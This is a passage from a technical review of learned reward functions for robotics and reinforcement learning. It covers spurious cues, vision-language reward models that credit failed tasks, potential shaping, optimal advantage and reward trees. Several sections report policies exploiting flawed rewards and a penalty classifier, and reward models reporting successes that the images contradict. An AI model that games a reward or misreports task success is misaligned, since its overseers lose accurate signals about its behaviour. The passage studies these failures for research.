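Mistakes in the comparisons also made policies worse. One simulated user chose answers at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed fewer than 3 percent of them. Rewards trained on these answers were at least as accurate on test pairs as rewards trained on perfect answers, but they produced far worse policies. In theory, such noise can help identify a reward, but only if people compare the same pair many times, and this user compared each pair once.

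Tien and colleagues used the EPIC distance between rewards to find where noise made the learned reward less accurate in Feeding. On the training states, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the ground truth than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

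The largest drop came from hiding a cause of the reward. When the Feeding network had no information about the food, the policy's success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward reached 0.990 without observing the food, so the robot didn't need this information to feed the person, but the reward network needed it to judge the feeding. (The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 in the first table, apparently because this comparison used a larger network.)

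### What larger networks and extra data did not fix

Larger reward networks steadily helped only in Feeding with the full set of comparisons. In Reacher, the policy at first improved as the reward network grew, then became worse than with the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse. One larger network was closer to the ground-truth reward than a smaller one on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

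In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the inputs needed to work this out, but more data, greater capacity, perfect answers and the removal of distractors still didn't produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network relied on a few variables that correlated with reward throughout a trajectory, instead of learning a rule in which each variable matters only in certain situations. The network's gradients barely changed over time, which fits this explanation.

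The optimised policies left the training distribution, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for leaving. They trained a classifier to distinguish the training states from the policy's states and subtracted a penalty based on its output. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The policy did even worse, and apparently found ways to exploit the classifier as well.

They also tried to bring the new states into the training data. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy and continued training both the reward and the policy. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly. This experiment was preliminary and doesn't show that collecting comparisons during training fails in general. Christiano and colleagues got good results that way in many tasks.

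### Classifiers that recognise the demonstrations

In adversarial imitation, the classifier that supplies the reward can tell the expert from the agent by recognising the recordings instead of the behaviour, as Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. If $D(s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to image $s$ coming from the expert, the reward is

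$$R(s) = -\log(1 - D(s))$$

An image with $D = 0.9$ earns 2.3, and one with $D = 0.1$ earns 0.1.

At first, the agent behaves so differently from the expert that the classifier can tell them apart by features of the task itself, such as whether the arm is holding the block. As the agent improves, this difference shrinks, and the classifier learns to rely on whatever differences remain. The agent cannot control some of these, such as the brightness of the image or the initial layout of the table. The reward then depends less and less on how well the agent does the task.

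In one task, the agent had to lift a red block and scored a point for each step the block was up, to a maximum of 200. An agent trained with an improved version of the standard method scored about 165. When Żołna and colleagues added two irrelevant blocks to the table, the score fell to about 30 because the classifier had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. To confirm this, they started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that the classifier could no longer use the layout to identify the expert, and the agent did much better. Darkening the gripper in the demonstrations also hurt the standard method, even though the researchers randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the images during training.

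Held-out data did expose this cue. The classifier's output was close to 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on, but below 0.5 on 25 new ones, so it labeled them as the agent's. The new demonstrations started from different layouts and therefore lacked the cue. In Feeding, by contrast, the test trajectories approached the mouth from the same side as the training trajectories, so the cue worked equally well on both.

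Żołna and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the first ten frames of each episode. Only irrelevant things can differ in these frames, because neither the expert nor the agent has done anything useful yet. Whenever the classifier's accuracy on them was at or above chance, an extra loss term trained it to stop using the difference it relied on. With this change, the agent scored about 155 with one block and about 180 with the extra blocks. The method doesn't require a list of spurious cues, but it would miss a cue that appears only later in an episode. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a similar mechanism and a method meant to make the classifier use features that remain predictive outside the training set.

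### Reward confusion with a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes people can compare only existing rollouts, because trying new policies is expensive or dangerous. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six gridworld tasks for studying spurious cues in this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If most rollouts go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and a reward network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other tasks, the goal is usually in the same place, the right door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow.

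The researchers limited poor rollouts to 10 percent of each dataset, reasoning that serious failures are rare in real recordings. This makes the confusion more likely, because an agent that stands still in the wrong place produces a poor rollout, and the limit keeps such examples rare.

Their remedy, called IMPEC, changes which rollouts people compare. The reward network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. IMPEC selects the rollout whose rank would give the most information about those weights, and people compare it with rollouts in a sorted list until its position is known. That position implies the results of other comparisons, so people don't have to make them. For example, inserting a rollout into a list of 29 takes at most five comparisons and shows how it compares with all 29.

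In a task with water and a strip of lava, ordinary preference learning had an average return of 8.70 over five runs, while IMPEC averaged 17.65 with the same number of answers, 300. Returns from ordinary learning also varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.83 compared with 1.97 for IMPEC, because it sometimes found the goal and sometimes learned the spurious cue. Over 25 runs of each method, ordinary learning failed six times and IMPEC failed twice.

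The evidence for IMPEC is fairly weak. The p-value for the difference in failures is 0.08. For average returns, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 in four tasks and is above 0.25 in the tasks with the key and the doors. With 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC was given, ordinary learning became about as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to mistakes, and one wrong answer during sorting can imply many wrong comparisons. IMPEC also can't make up for evidence missing from the rollouts. For example, if the water is calm only at the goal in every rollout, no ranking can separate the effect of calm water from that of reaching the goal.

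### Reward models that judge video

Many recent robot rewards come from large vision-language models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and estimate how much of the task is done. Earlier, a drawer task showed that one of them, Robometer, gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues also explain why the usual checks missed this. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, which looks good. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. These made up only 17 percent of the failures, and successes outscored the rest about 91 percent of the time:

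$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Training on Robometer's scores raised task success by 10.2 percentage points even as wrong-drawer failures became more common, so watching the success rate wouldn't have revealed this problem either.

In another of their tasks, the cue was a location. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube of nearly the same red close by. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube it was. When the wrong cube started in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the researchers swapped the cubes, training with the same reward reduced them from 18 percent to zero. A designer who had tested only the second layout would have concluded that the reward distinguished the cubes correctly.

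Other models make similar mistakes. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot puts an egg there instead. The correct score is 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, but two versions of the reward model RoboReward give 4 and 5. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that should have placed a toy on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

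*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model as the only source of reward for policies that start from random actions. With GPT-5 as the reward model, policies succeeded at least half the time in 7 of 40 tasks. With SOLE-R1, a smaller model trained for this purpose, they did so in 24. Many policies trained on GPT-5's scores earned high predicted progress without doing the task.

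The researchers reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a success that the images contradict | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| Relies on cues that accompany success, such as a gripper near a handle | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| Can't tell an object's state from an incomplete view | 11% | 13% | 29% |

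They don't say how many of the 100 rollouts came from each model, so some of these percentages may rest on few cases. A separate experiment links the problem to narrow training data. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos and versions of them with parts reversed, without real failed attempts, it gave too much credit to states that only looked close to the goal, and policies exploited this more often.

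*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, makes errors comparable to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from 2025. In one recording, the robot drops a product into the wrong basket, but the model's progress estimate still rises to the maximum. In another, the robot correctly puts a bottle opener in a drawer, and the model's final estimate is 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which doesn't show the placement. These two examples don't show how often the model errs.

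Combining camera views reduces the dependence on viewpoint. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer to process several synchronised views together, which reduced errors in estimating progress by 41 to 69 percent compared with averaging separate estimates from each view. More cameras are unlikely to help with the egg and the onion, since the video already showed the onion lying on the table.

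## Can potential shaping be removed from a reward before people look at it?

A learned reward can be hard to read even when nothing is wrong with it, because potential shaping can change every value in a reward function without changing the best policy. A reader may mistake these changes for faults or fail to see the goal behind them. If researchers could remove the shaping first, the remaining reward would be easier to judge.

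### The shaping theorem

Shaping began as a way to help agents learn faster by adding small rewards for progress, but badly chosen rewards change the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number, and replace the reward $R$ with

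$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policies for any potential and any environment. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Any other change can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer has to know more about the environment to be sure the change is harmless.

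To prove that shaping is safe, add up the extra terms along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ with the usual discounting:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, and discounting shrinks the remaining positive term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return equally and preserves the ranking of policies. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for random starting states, where the shift is minus their average potential.

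### A corridor

Take a corridor of four squares in a row, A, B, C and G. The agent earns 1 for entering G, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9. Let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, which gives −3, −2, −1 and 0. The shaped rewards for walking to the goal are

- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2
- B to C: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1
- C to G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 2.0

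The return from A was 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 before shaping. It is now 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 3.81, an increase of $-\Phi(A) = 3$.

The agent can't gain an advantage by walking back and forth, because a move from C to B now earns −0.8. Shuttling between C and B forever is worth 1 in total, and entering G from C is worth 2. Before shaping, these were worth 0 and 1, so the difference between them hasn't changed. A plain bonus for progress can make shuttling the better choice. If the designer added 0.5 for each step towards G and subtracted nothing for steps away, shuttling from C would be worth about 2.37 and entering G only 1.5.

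The guarantee has two conditions. First, the discount factor in the shaping term must match the agent's. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 trained on the shaped rewards above, shuttling from C would be worth about 14.5, and the agent would never enter G.

The other concerns the end of an episode. After $N$ steps, the discounted shaping terms sum to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the potential of the final state affects the return unless it is zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists zero potential in all terminal states as the only requirement on $\Phi$ when episodes are finite. In the corridor, a potential of −1.11 at G and 0 elsewhere would reduce the reward for entering G to 1 − 0.9 × 1.11, or about 0, which would make it almost the same as every other reward and hide the goal.

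### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave look for the shaping that makes a learned reward easiest for a person to read, rather than adding shaping to help an agent learn. They call this preprocessing. The researcher decides which rewards count as equivalent, chooses a measure of complexity, and searches the equivalent rewards for the least complex one.

In their experiments, two rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, so the search is for a potential. In a gridworld, the potential is a table with one value per square, and in mountain car it is usually a small neural network. Gradient descent adjusts the potential until the objective stops falling. In the shaped corridor, for example, raising the new potential at A by 0.1 changes the reward for A to B from 1.2 to 1.1 and the reward for B to A from −0.7 to −0.61, so the sum of their absolute values falls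 by 0.19.

The learned reward stays fixed. The method needs only the reward's output for each transition, so it works with any kind of reward model, including one that isn't differentiable.

Jenner and Gleave use two costs. The sparsity cost is low when most rewards are close to zero, so that a reader can concentrate on the few that aren't:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r(s,a,s'))\big]$$

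The smoothness cost is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next, so that a reader can follow a trend:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_{t+1} - r_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In both costs, $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. For the gridworlds, the averages are over all possible transitions. For mountain car, they are over transitions like those shown.

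They don't claim that either cost captures what makes a reward readable. A reward that takes one value in one half of the board and another value in the other half is neither sparse nor close to zero, but it is easy to understand. They therefore suggest computing several versions with different costs and letting the reader choose. The best cost also depends on the display. For a saliency map, sparse gradients might be better than sparse rewards.

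### What the method recovered

The easiest test uses a simple reward that the researchers have shaped themselves, because they then know that an equivalent simple reward exists. Jenner and Gleave shaped the goal reward on their 10-by-10 board in three ways: with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. In each case, both cost functions recovered something close to the original reward.

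The method also worked on a non-sparse reward that favours a diagonal path to the goal. The sparsity cost of this reward is fairly high, but the costs of its shaped versions are even higher. The choice between the absolute value and the logarithm made very little difference.

Preprocessing left the learned gridworld rewards noisy, although the goal tended to stand out a little more in those trained on preference comparisons. It helped more in mountain car, where Jenner and Gleave trained two reward networks on synthetic comparisons. The first network's comparisons followed the true reward. To imitate people, who tend to reward partial progress, the researchers shaped the true reward for the second network's comparisons with the optimal value function, which gives the highest return the agent can expect from each state. Preprocessing simplified the trace over an expert's rollouts for both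 networks, but it helped the second more. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

### Is the remaining noise real?

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise probably reflects errors in the learned reward. If the network had learned the true reward plus some complicated shaping, the method should have found the simple version, as it did when they added the shaping by hand.

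In the gridworlds, the reward table has up to 500 entries, while the potential has 100, one for each square. Adjusting the potential therefore can't cancel independent errors across the reward table.

The telescoping sum also gives an exact test of whether two rewards differ only by shaping. Shaping adds $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return over $n$ steps. This amount depends only on the route's start, end and length. An agent can reach the square diagonally above it by going right and then up, or up and then right, and shaping adds the same amount to both routes. Suppose the true reward gives both routes a return of 0, but a learned reward gives 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. No potential can remove that difference of 0.2, so the learned reward differs from the true one by more than shaping.

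The evidence from mountain car is a little weaker than Jenner and Gleave's conclusion suggests. When they shaped the true mountain car reward by hand, the logarithmic costs recovered it exactly, up to a constant, for the two linear potentials. For a more complex potential, the logarithmic costs produced a reward much simpler than the shaped one but did not fully recover the true reward, and the absolute-value costs did worse. Some of the noise left in the learned rewards could therefore come from the search failing to find the best potential.

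A real error may also be harmless. If a network learned the corridor reward perfectly except that it gave −0.05 for moving from B to A, no potential could remove the error, but the best policy would still be to walk straight to G.

### When the simplest reward is not the natural one

The corridor is small enough to check whether the reward with the lowest cost is the one a person would choose. The table lists all five moves that are possible before the episode ends. In the last column, the potential is the optimal value function, which is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0 at G.

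| Move | Original reward | Shaped by distance | Shaped by optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| B to C | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| C to B | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| C to G | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total absolute reward | 1 | 5.8 | 0.361 |

The version of the reward shaped by the optimal value has a total of 0.361, the lowest that any potential gives. Minimizing the sparsity cost would therefore replace the reward for reaching G with two small penalties for walking away from it, although most people would describe the task as reaching G, which matches the original reward. The logarithmic version of the cost is also lower for the shaped reward, at about 0.33 compared with 0.69 for the original.

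The trouble comes from measuring the size of the rewards instead of counting the nonzero ones. The original has one nonzero reward, fewer than any other version, while the version shaped by optimal value has two. Jenner and Gleave can't use the count because it has no useful gradient and because learned rewards are rarely exactly zero.

Which version of the reward has the lowest total also depends on the size of the task. A longer corridor has more possible moves in the wrong direction, and each adds a penalty to the version shaped by optimal value. That version's total is 0.99 with eight squares before G and 1.08 with nine, at which point the original reward has the lowest total. This may be why the method recovered a recognisable goal on a 10-by-10 board.

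The choice of transitions matters even more. An expert in the corridor only moves from A to B, B to C and C to G. Shaping by optimal value makes the reward 0 on all three moves, so a cost computed from expert rollouts, including the smoothness cost, would favour this completely flat trace. In its absolute-value form, the smoothness cost also couldn't distinguish between the other two versions, because the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1 change by 1 in total, and so do the shaped rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 2.0. Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car traces come from expert rollouts, so a sufficiently flexible potential could have hidden part of the reward there. Including moves that an expert avoids makes it harder for a potential to hide the reward.

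### An advantage mistaken for a reward

The last column of the table is known as the *optimal advantage*. It measures how much return the agent loses by taking a given action instead of the best one:

$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*$ is the optimal value function. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. In a corridor where moves always succeed, the advantage is the same as the reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$.

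A reward network may learn this function without anyone intending it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, question the usual assumption that people compare clips by the total reward in each. In their example, every step has a reward of −1 and both clips are two steps long. The agent makes the best possible moves towards its destination in one clip, while in the other its moves lower its return by 4 compared with the best ones. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the clip with the better decisions.

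Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge clips by *regret*, the return lost through poor decisions. The regret of a step is minus its advantage, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_1 A^* - \sum_2 A^*)}}$$

which gives about 98 percent in the example. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the advantage in place of the reward. If people answer this way and a researcher fits a network with the standard method, the network will approximate the advantage, although the researcher will call it a reward.

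Training a policy on an advantage function instead of the true reward may not make it worse. The exact optimal advantage is a shaped version of the true reward, so both have the same optimal policies. It is also easy to learn from, because the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster from an approximate advantage than from the true reward in 100 small gridworlds.

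The mistake is more confusing for someone inspecting the network. In the corridor, the square next to the goal would show a reward of 0 for entering it. A reader who expected the network to reward reaching G would conclude that it had not learned the task, even though it had learned the best move in every square.

Errors in the approximation can also do damage. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. If a network learned the corridor's advantage plus 0.2, the agent would earn 0.2 for entering G, but shuttling between C and B forever would be worth 1. Knox and colleagues predicted that such loops would explain when treating the advantage as a reward does better or worse than taking the action with the highest advantage. In 1,080 comparisons in tiny gridworlds, the two approaches performed differently in 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of those.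 Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, with no further reward, brought the best action's value in each state closer to 0.

A program that followed the regret model supplied all the preferences in these experiments. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which that model fitted human answers better than the standard one, but acknowledge that it doesn't describe everyone. A network trained on human answers could learn something closer to a reward, an advantage or a mixture of the two.

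Preprocessing might help in such cases, since an exact advantage differs from the true reward only by shaping. Jenner and Gleave's second mountain-car network is a rough test, because they shaped the true reward with the optimal value function before generating the comparisons. Preprocessing helped most there. In a task like the short corridor, however, preprocessing for sparsity would leave the advantage unchanged.

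### Separating the shaping during training

Fu and colleagues try to keep shaping out of the reward from the beginning. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, their classifier calculates $D$, the probability that a transition came from the expert, from a learned function $f$ and the probability that the current policy would take the same action:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

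If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and the classifier can only guess, so $D$ is 1/2 everywhere. Then $e^f$ must equal the expert's probability of taking the action. With no restrictions on $f$, the result is again the expert's advantage function. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward network $g$ and a second network $h$ that serves as a potential:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

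Because $g$ receives only the current state, it can't easily represent an advantage, which depends on the action. The term $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, a perfectly trained $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the optimal value function plus a constant. Anyone inspecting such a model should therefore plot $g$ instead of the full $f$.

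The proof also requires the environment's moves to link all the states in a certain way. A board on which the agent has to move to an adjacent square at every step fails this condition. If the board is coloured like a chessboard, the potential is 1 on black squares and 0 on white ones, and the discount factor is 0.9, then shaping adds −1 whenever the agent leaves a black square and 0.9 whenever it leaves a white one. These amounts depend only on the current square, so $g$ could contain them. Allowing the agent to stay where it is solves the problem, because shaping then adds −0.1 when the agent stays on a black square and −1 when it leaves, and a function of the current square can't give both values.

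Fu and colleagues learned rewards in randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. A state-only $g$ recovered the true reward, while a $g$ that also took the action as input learned a shaped advantage. When they changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, but policies trained on the other reward did only slightly better than random.

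They also trained a four-legged robot to run, then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained from scratch on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, averaged over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a policy copied from the undamaged robot scored −58.8.

Restricting the reward to states is a disadvantage when the true reward depends on actions, as in Reacher, which penalizes torque. In imitation without any change to the environment, state-only rewards scored 891.9 on the running task HalfCheetah, compared with 1,839.8 for rewards that could depend on the action. The difference was much smaller on three other tasks.

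### Does shaping survive a change of environment?

Jenner and Gleave treat shaped rewards as equivalent in every environment, while Fu and colleagues warn that shaping can fail when the environment changes. Both are right, because they are describing different kinds of reward function. If a reward function receives the next state, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ uses the state the agent actually reaches, so shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If it receives only the state and the action, the learned shaping reflects the next state that the action led to during training, so it can change the optimal policy when the action leads somewhere else.

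Suppose a network of the second kind has learned the corridor's advantage. It gives 0 for moving right in any square. Moving left earns −0.19 in C, −0.171 in B and −0.081 in A, where the agent used to bump into the end wall. Suppose we then block the way from C to the goal and put a new goal to the left of A. The best policy for this reward is to push against the new wall forever, because every step towards the new goal earns a negative reward. Fu and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they moved a wall in a maze. With rewards that depended on the action, the agent followed its old path, which was now blocked.

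### Allowing more rewards to count as equivalent

Jenner and Gleave suggest that considering a wider set of equivalent rewards might remove more noise. Skalse and colleagues describe which changes to a reward are harmless and when.

| Change to the reward | What stays the same | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive constant | The order of all policies | Any environment |
| Potential shaping | The order of all policies | Any environment, if the reward receives the next state |
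| Moving reward between possible next states, with the average unchanged | The order of all policies | Only with the same transition probabilities |
| Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies, but not the order of the others | Only with the same transition probabilities |

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the changes in the first three rows, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies in a given environment. The usual measures of distance between two rewards use this idea by converting each reward to a standard form before comparing them. *STARC* (2023) does this for shaping and for moving reward between next states, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) does it for shaping when the data covers few transitions.

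Moving reward between next states shows why a wider set can mislead a reader. Suppose the floor at C is slippery, so an attempt to enter G succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at C. A reward of 1 for entering G averages 0.8 per attempt. A reward of 4 for slipping and 0 for entering G also averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The two rewards are equivalent as long as the floor stays equally slippery, but no designer who saw the second would approve it. If the floor dried, an agent trained on the second reward would have no reason to enter G.

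The last row of the table allows even more changes to the reward, so a search could remove the harmless −0.05 for moving from B to A, which shaping can't remove. But many readers want to know about such errors, in case the reward is later used with a different environment or an agent that never finds the best policy.

Later papers also choose the simplest reward from a set of equivalent ones, though not always to prepare it for display. Skalse and Abate define standard forms that are the smallest among all rewards that differ by shaping or by moving reward between next states. They note that some measures of size don't give a unique smallest reward.

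Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from an expert's policy instead of a learned reward. They assume that the expert chooses with some randomness, in a way that balances reward against keeping its options open. Any reward that explains the policy $\pi$ then has the form

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

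where $\nu$ can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. This is a shaped version of $\log \pi$, with $-\nu$ as the potential. From these rewards, Shehab and colleagues select one that changes as few times as possible over the course of an episode. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, and starts a new period when none can. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes, so they avoid the substitution of size for count that causes trouble in the corridor. But it needs the environment's transition probabilities and a finite list of states, which rules out most robots and video games.

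*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions. It shows that shaping terms are exactly the rewards under which no action has an advantage over another, whatever policy the agent follows. This explains why demonstrations in one environment can't reveal them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Jenner and Gleave's method as a way to evaluate reward models but adds no new results.

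### Equivalent rewards can train differently

The shaping theorem is about the best policies, which a real algorithm may not find. In the original corridor, an agent that starts with no knowledge gets no feedback until it happens to enter G. With the rewards shaped by distance, its first step toward G earns 1.2.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) covers algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state. It shows that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Shaping is therefore a kind of prior belief about which states are good, and a wrong belief takes time to unlearn. Course slides from Brown University (2024) likewise note that a terrible potential leaves the best policy unchanged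 but can slow learning and waste exploration.

Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that, with preprocessing, a person inspects the simplified reward while the agent trains on the original, and that the two may lead to different policies, especially in tasks where good policies are hard to find. If the agent trained on the simplified reward instead, it might lose helpful shaping. Wehner and colleagues raise a related objection, that interpretable forms of reward, including this one, can make a method perform worse.

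Preprocessing can hide whether a reward is easy or hard to learn from. If the potential in the corridor were plus the distance instead of minus, moving from A to B would earn −1.2 and moving back would earn 0.7. The best policy would still be to walk to G, but the agent's early rewards would favor moving away from it. Perfect preprocessing would make both versions look the same, with a reward of 1 at the goal. Researchers can keep this information by plotting the potential they removed next to the simplified reward, which takes only one extra number per square in a gridworld.

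## What do tree-structured and decomposed reward models make readable?

Researchers can interpret a trained reward network by fitting a simpler model to it. For example, they can run the network on thousands of transitions and train a small decision tree to predict its outputs. People read this tree, called a *surrogate*, but the agent still trains on the network. Bewley and colleagues distinguish analysis of a finished reward, such as Russell and Santos's 2019 work on feature importance, from rewards that are simple enough to read directly.

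A surrogate can misdescribe the network. In the earlier example, the reward was correct except for an extra 0.02 per step in one corner. A small tree trained to match it would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring the corner, yet the agent would go there and stay. Some networks may also have no good simple description. For example, the linear model that Wehner and colleagues tried predicted their learned reward poorly.

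If the tree itself computes the reward, without a separate neural network, the agent trains on the same rules that people read. Those rules may still describe the task incorrectly.

### From comparisons to a tree

A reward tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an aircraft's altitude is below 50, to sort each transition into a leaf. Every transition in a leaf gets the same reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such trees from comparisons, and Bewley and colleagues later refined it. The tree's output jumps at each threshold instead of changing smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent can't choose the tests. The method therefore works in four stages.

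The first stage estimates one return for each whole trajectory, ignoring individual steps. It chooses the returns that best predict the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Bewley and Lecue had used a different statistical model because their Bradley-Terry estimates were near 0 for most trajectories and several orders of magnitude higher for a few. Bewley and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model with another procedure, rescaled the results, and found that the choice of model made little difference.

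The second stage turns returns into leaf rewards. Let $g_i$ be the estimated return of trajectory $i$, $T_i$ its length, and $n_{il}$ the number of steps it spends in leaf $l$. The leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Every step gets an equal share of its trajectory's return, and a leaf's reward is the average share of the steps inside it. Suppose a tree has two leaves and the data consists of three 10-step trajectories.

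| Trajectory | Estimated return | Share per step | Steps in leaf 1 | Steps in leaf 2 | Return according to the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 4.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

Leaf 1 gets (8 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.4) / 11, or about 0.84, and leaf 2 gets (2 × 1.0 + 7 × 0.4 + 10 × 0) / 19, or about 0.25. Adding up these rewards ranks the trajectories correctly but narrows the gaps between their returns.

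Leaf 2 gets a reward of 0.25 per step even though trajectory C spent all its time there and had a return of zero. The formula doesn't distinguish the steps that made A and B good from the others, so the steps they spent in leaf 2 count as much as the rest. Fitting the two leaf rewards by least squares would give about 1.26 and 0.01, which reproduces all three returns to within 0.2. Bewley and Lecue tried least squares but abandoned it because it assigned extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had entered, even if those trajectories spent only one step there.

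The cruder formula can also fail. In FoodLava, a maze with lava to avoid and food to reach, Bewley and Lecue learned a reward from human volunteers' comparisons. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food, so equal shares gave the whole upper third a large positive reward. The agent learned to get through most of the maze but had no incentive to reach the food.

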